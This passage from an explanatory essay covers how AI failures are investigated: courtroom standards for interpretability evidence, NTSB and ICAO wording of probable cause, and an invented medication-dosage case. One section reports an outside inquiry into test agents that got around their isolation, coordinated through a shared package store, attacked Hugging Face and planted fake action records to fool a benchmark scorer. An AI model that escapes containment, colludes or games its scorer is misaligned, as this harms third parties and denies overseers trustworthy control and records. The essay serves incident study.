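If the expert claims only that certain words were in the training data, corpus search most resembles simple DNA analysis, because two experts with the same corpus should find the same documents. Naming a cause from feature labels alone is closer to bite-mark analysis, because people see patterns even in the passages that most activate random directions in a model. Interventions resemble fingerprint analysis in 2009, when examiners had a sensible procedure and a record of successes, but no large study had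 measured how often they were wrong.

### Why a judge might admit the evidence

Abebe and colleagues explain that the US rules are fairly lenient, even for experts. The rules favor letting juries hear imperfect evidence and discount it, rather than having judges exclude it. Appeals courts also defer to the trial judge's decision on whether to admit evidence. The Sixth Circuit's decision on STRmix shows that a court may accept a method without an error rate for each situation in which an expert might use it.

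The patient can also argue that this supplier is unusually able to test the expert's work. If it holds the model's weights, it can rerun every intervention, try other settings and show the jury any result the expert left out. Its lawyers can ask the expert how many layers they tried and what happened in the controls. If the judge excluded the evidence, the supplier's own engineers might be the only people able to explain the model's behaviour.

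### Why a judge might exclude it

The patient's expert has to show that the method is reliable, but can't give an error rate for identifying the cause of a model's mistake. Cross-examination also works best when the opponent has that number. Judges admitted bite-mark evidence for decades, and cross-examination did not prevent wrongful convictions. A civil claim carries no risk of prison, but the jury would still be asked to trust a method whose error rate is unknown.

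The judge could also exclude the evidence under Rule 403 if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Dellefave expects parties to dispute this, because jurors tend to assume that computer output is true. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder are especially risky, because jurors who read a fluent account of the model's confusion may forget how often the details in such accounts are wrong.

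Either side can also object that it lacks the access it needs to check the other's evidence. If the supplier offers an attribution graph to show that the clinic's leaflet was to blame, the patient's expert may be unable to check it without the weights and the transcoder. Dellefave advises lawyers who oppose AI evidence to demand the algorithm and the training data early, and notes that judges can protect trade secrets with sealed records and protective orders. If the judge can't give the opponent enough access to repeat the analysis, that is a good reason to exclude the analysis.

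The judge can admit part of the testimony and exclude the rest. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that a judge may reject an opinion when there is too great a gap between the data and the conclusion. In the dosage case, the expert could testify that removing the leaflet cut overdoses from 47 to 18 in a thousand runs, because the supplier can repeat that test and the sampling error is easy to calculate. The gap is much wider if the expert then uses feature labels and an autoencoder's description to conclude that the model confused its units. A judge could reasonably admit the first opinion and exclude the second.

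## Wording an official finding of cause

An accident board tries to prevent the next overdose and leaves damages to a court, so it can publish an explanation that is only likely and recommend repairs based on it. Readers then need to know how strongly the evidence supports each part of the explanation.

### How a board reaches probable cause

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. Its governing statute (on govinfo) requires it to establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of each one. Parties to the investigation, such as the airline and the manufacturer, provide technical experts. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, the parties are not adversaries, and the investigation does not determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. Specialist groups write factual reports, staff draft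 an analysis, and the Board's members vote on the findings, the probable cause and the safety recommendations.

Most other countries follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN agency ICAO maintains. According to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), a final report has four parts: factual information, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. The conclusions list the findings, which include anything important the investigators established, and then the causes, the contributing factors or both.

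At a 2008 meeting, ICAO delegates noted that readers could confuse "causes" in a safety report with "causes" in proceedings about blame. The meeting's text let countries use either "causes" or "contributing factors" and recommended that ICAO define the second term. ICAO later defined contributing factors as actions, events or conditions whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less serious. That definition suits a language model, because an investigator can, for example, remove a leaflet from the prompt, rerun the model and count how many overdoses remain.

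The pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues in *Removal of causes in final reports* that boards should stop using the word "cause" altogether because it oversimplifies accidents and invites blame. It prefers Australia's categories, which separate contributing factors from "other factors that increase risk". The distinction is useful for AI failures because tests often reveal a dangerous tendency without showing that it affected the event under investigation.

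### Likely, most likely and undetermined

TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators recovered more than 95% of the aircraft from the sea, but the wreckage did not show what had ignited the fuel vapour in the centre wing tank.

The NTSB's 2000 report was more confident about some parts of the explanation than others. It gave the tank explosion as the probable cause without qualification. The Board could not determine the source of the ignition "with certainty", but found that the most likely one was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage in through the fuel gauge wiring. It could not determine where in the tank the ignition happened. The contributing factors included a design approach that relied entirely on keeping ignition sources out of fuel tanks. The Board could recommend making the vapour less flammable without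 knowing which wire had failed.

A board can also decline to name a cause. United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991. Its flight data recorder stored only five kinds of measurement. In 1992 the NTSB reported that it could not find conclusive evidence to explain the crash, and named a rudder-system fault and severe air turbulence as the most likely possibilities. After a second 737 crashed and a third briefly went out of control, tests showed that a jammed valve could make the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command. In 2001 the Board revised its finding and concluded that this had most likely happened on Flight 585. If the 1992 report had blamed the weather, investigators might have had less reason to keep looking.

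The NTSB does not appear to attach fixed percentages to words such as "likely". Someone investigating an AI failure can often give a measured rate alongside such a word.

### Why the report stays out of damages suits

Under the statute, no part of a Board report on an accident may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages arising from a matter in the report (text on govinfo). However, litigants may use the investigators' factual accident reports. The regulation in eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* separates these from the Board's accident report, which contains the probable cause.

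Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It* describes how a federal court in Washington State applied the rule in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*. The court struck the Board's report and the parts of an expert's declaration that used it, even though one side argued that it had relied only on factual findings. Related rules limit testimony by the Board's employees, partly to preserve the Board's impartiality, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2014).

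Unlike the patient's expert, a board does not have to satisfy Rule 702. It can name the most likely of several explanations by eliminating the others, criticise a regulator that nobody is suing, or recommend a repair for a fault that it only suspects. For example, it could report that the dosage model may carry numbers over from milligrams and ask the developer to investigate. A court might admit only the counts of overdoses with and without the leaflet.

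Even with this protection, a critical report can affect press coverage, regulators and settlement talks. No equivalent US statute appears to cover reports on AI incidents, so a developer has more reason to worry about how outside investigators word their conclusions.

### An inquiry with limited access

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent had a hacking exercise from a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack.

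*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results of an outside inquiry. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

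They also measured how complete their record was. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the second visit contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. To check the final set, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had produced each one. They found it for 93 and identified a likely author for six more. A board should publish a check like this, because a finding that something did not happen depends on how much of the record the investigators saw.

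The inquiry used no evidence from the models' activations. The investigators could not question the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. For the same reason, they could not resample its decisions, as Anthropic did with its own models after its own incidents. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading of the transcripts, although copies of that model had also taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained fake records of the agents' actions, which the attacking agents had inserted while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's scorer. The investigators found only small tests of this kind, but could not rule out better fakes that they had missed.

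OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether safeguards worked, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues write at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

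A company that joins an NTSB investigation signs a form agreeing not to withhold any relevant information. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the law should require comparable access after serious AI incidents. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR proposes fuller inquiries that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, and says they could take weeks or months.

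Wijk and colleagues' conclusions about motive need careful wording. They write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer. Their AI analysts had classified 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 had expressed interest in the scorer. That supports a finding about what the agents wrote, but Anthropic made its July mistake by treating written reasoning as proof of belief. They also write that impossible exercises drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This is plausible, since the benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible, but testing it would mean running the same model on exercises it could solve. The investigators say they don't know why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

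### Five statements and the evidence each needs

A board investigating an AI failure could word its finding of cause using a fixed set of statements and require minimum evidence for each one. The examples use invented numbers for the dosage case.

| Statement | Minimum evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output was reproducible | The exact weights, logged input and sampling settings, with enough reruns to estimate a rate | "The model gave the tenfold dose in 47 of 1,000 runs." |
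| This input feature raised its rate | The same number of runs with only that feature changed, and a control with an irrelevant change | "Without the wrong leaflet, the count fell to 18." |
| This internal state was present | A reading method tested on fresh examples, with a false-alarm rate from matched conversations that went well | "A probe detected the leaflet's strength just before the dose. It gives a false alarm in 2% of matched conversations." |
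| This internal state made a difference | A change to that state in the original model, compared with similar changes to other active features, and a prediction filed in advance | "Replacing one activation with its value from a run with the right leaflet cut the count from 47 to 11." |
| This training data caused the tendency | Several models retrained with the data, several without it, and several with an equal amount of random data removed | "The Board makes no finding, because nobody retrained the model." |

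The statements are in rough order of the access they require, but a later one is not always stronger evidence of cause. The probe reading, for example, is weaker evidence than the leaflet test above it. A board can also skip statements. For instance, the study that retrained OLMo 2 without suspect preference pairs linked the data to the model's harmful answers without explaining the computation in between.

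All five describe a tendency, so a finding about one patient also needs either a replay with the recorded random numbers or an estimate of how often the suspected cause would have changed the outcome.

When the evidence doesn't establish a cause, the board should write "undetermined" and say why. The evidence may be lost, nobody may have run the test, or the test may have given an unclear result. A regulator can respond differently to each, for instance by requiring companies to keep weights longer if the evidence was lost.

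Wijk and colleagues could establish what the agents did and wrote in the Hugging Face attack, but they could not have made any of the five statements about the main model, because all five require running it. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack, but they influenced one another, so the figure is not a rate from independent reruns.

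### Two findings for the dosage case

In this invented example, the investigator has the results in the table. The attribution graph also shows a path from the prescription's "5 mg" to the answer, but nobody has tested that path by changing it. A corpus search has found a forum post with the same wrong dose. A simple program that compares each dose with the prescription would have blocked all 47 overdoses, but the clinic had not installed one.

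This draft claims too much:

> The probable cause of the overdose was that the model confused milligrams with millilitres, which it learned to do from posts on medical forums. The clinic's leaflet was not a factor.

The evidence supports this one:

> The probable cause of the overdose was that the clinic software retrieved a leaflet for a weaker version of the medicine, which made the assistant more likely to answer "5 mL". The lack of an automatic dose check contributed. Without the leaflet, the assistant still gave the tenfold dose in 18 of 1,000 runs. The Board could not determine why, because nobody tested the suspected path inside the model or retrained the model.

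| First draft | Second draft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "confusion of milligrams with millilitres" | "retrieval of a leaflet for a weaker version" | The confusion rests on feature labels and an untested path, while removing the leaflet changed the rate |
| "which it learned from posts on medical forums" | "could not determine why" | A matching post is not evidence of influence without retraining or a similar test |
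| "was not a factor" | "made the assistant more likely to answer" | Overdoses fell from 47 to 18 without the leaflet |
| No rate for the remaining fault | "in 18 of 1,000 runs" | Correcting the leaflet will not make the assistant safe |
| Nothing about the clinic's safeguards | "The lack of an automatic dose check contributed" | The check would have stopped the harm whatever caused the wrong answer |

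The word "probable" needs support too, because the model usually gave the right dose even with the wrong leaflet. The share of overdoses that would not have happened without the leaflet is at least

(47 − 18) / 47 ≈ 62%.

With 1,000 runs of each kind, the 95% interval for that figure is about 35% to 78%, so the true value could be below half. Ten times as many runs with the same rates would narrow the interval to about 55% to 68%, which would justify "probably" for a typical overdose on this prompt.

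The replay with the recorded random numbers answers the question more directly for this patient, because it shows that the software would have drawn "0" without the leaflet. The board can add this result as a separate finding if the investigator has confirmed how the clinic's system samples tokens.

The clinic might object that a good assistant would have noticed that the leaflet didn't match the bottle. It may be right, and the tendency behind the other 18 overdoses may have helped to cause this one. But nobody has removed that tendency and replayed the conversation, so for now the tendency belongs among Australia's "other factors that increase risk".

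The choice of draft also affects the repairs. A board that adopted the first draft would probably recommend removing forum posts from the next model's training data, and the clinic would keep serving the wrong leaflet. The second draft supports correcting the leaflet database and installing the dose check immediately, while the developer looks for the source of the remaining errors.
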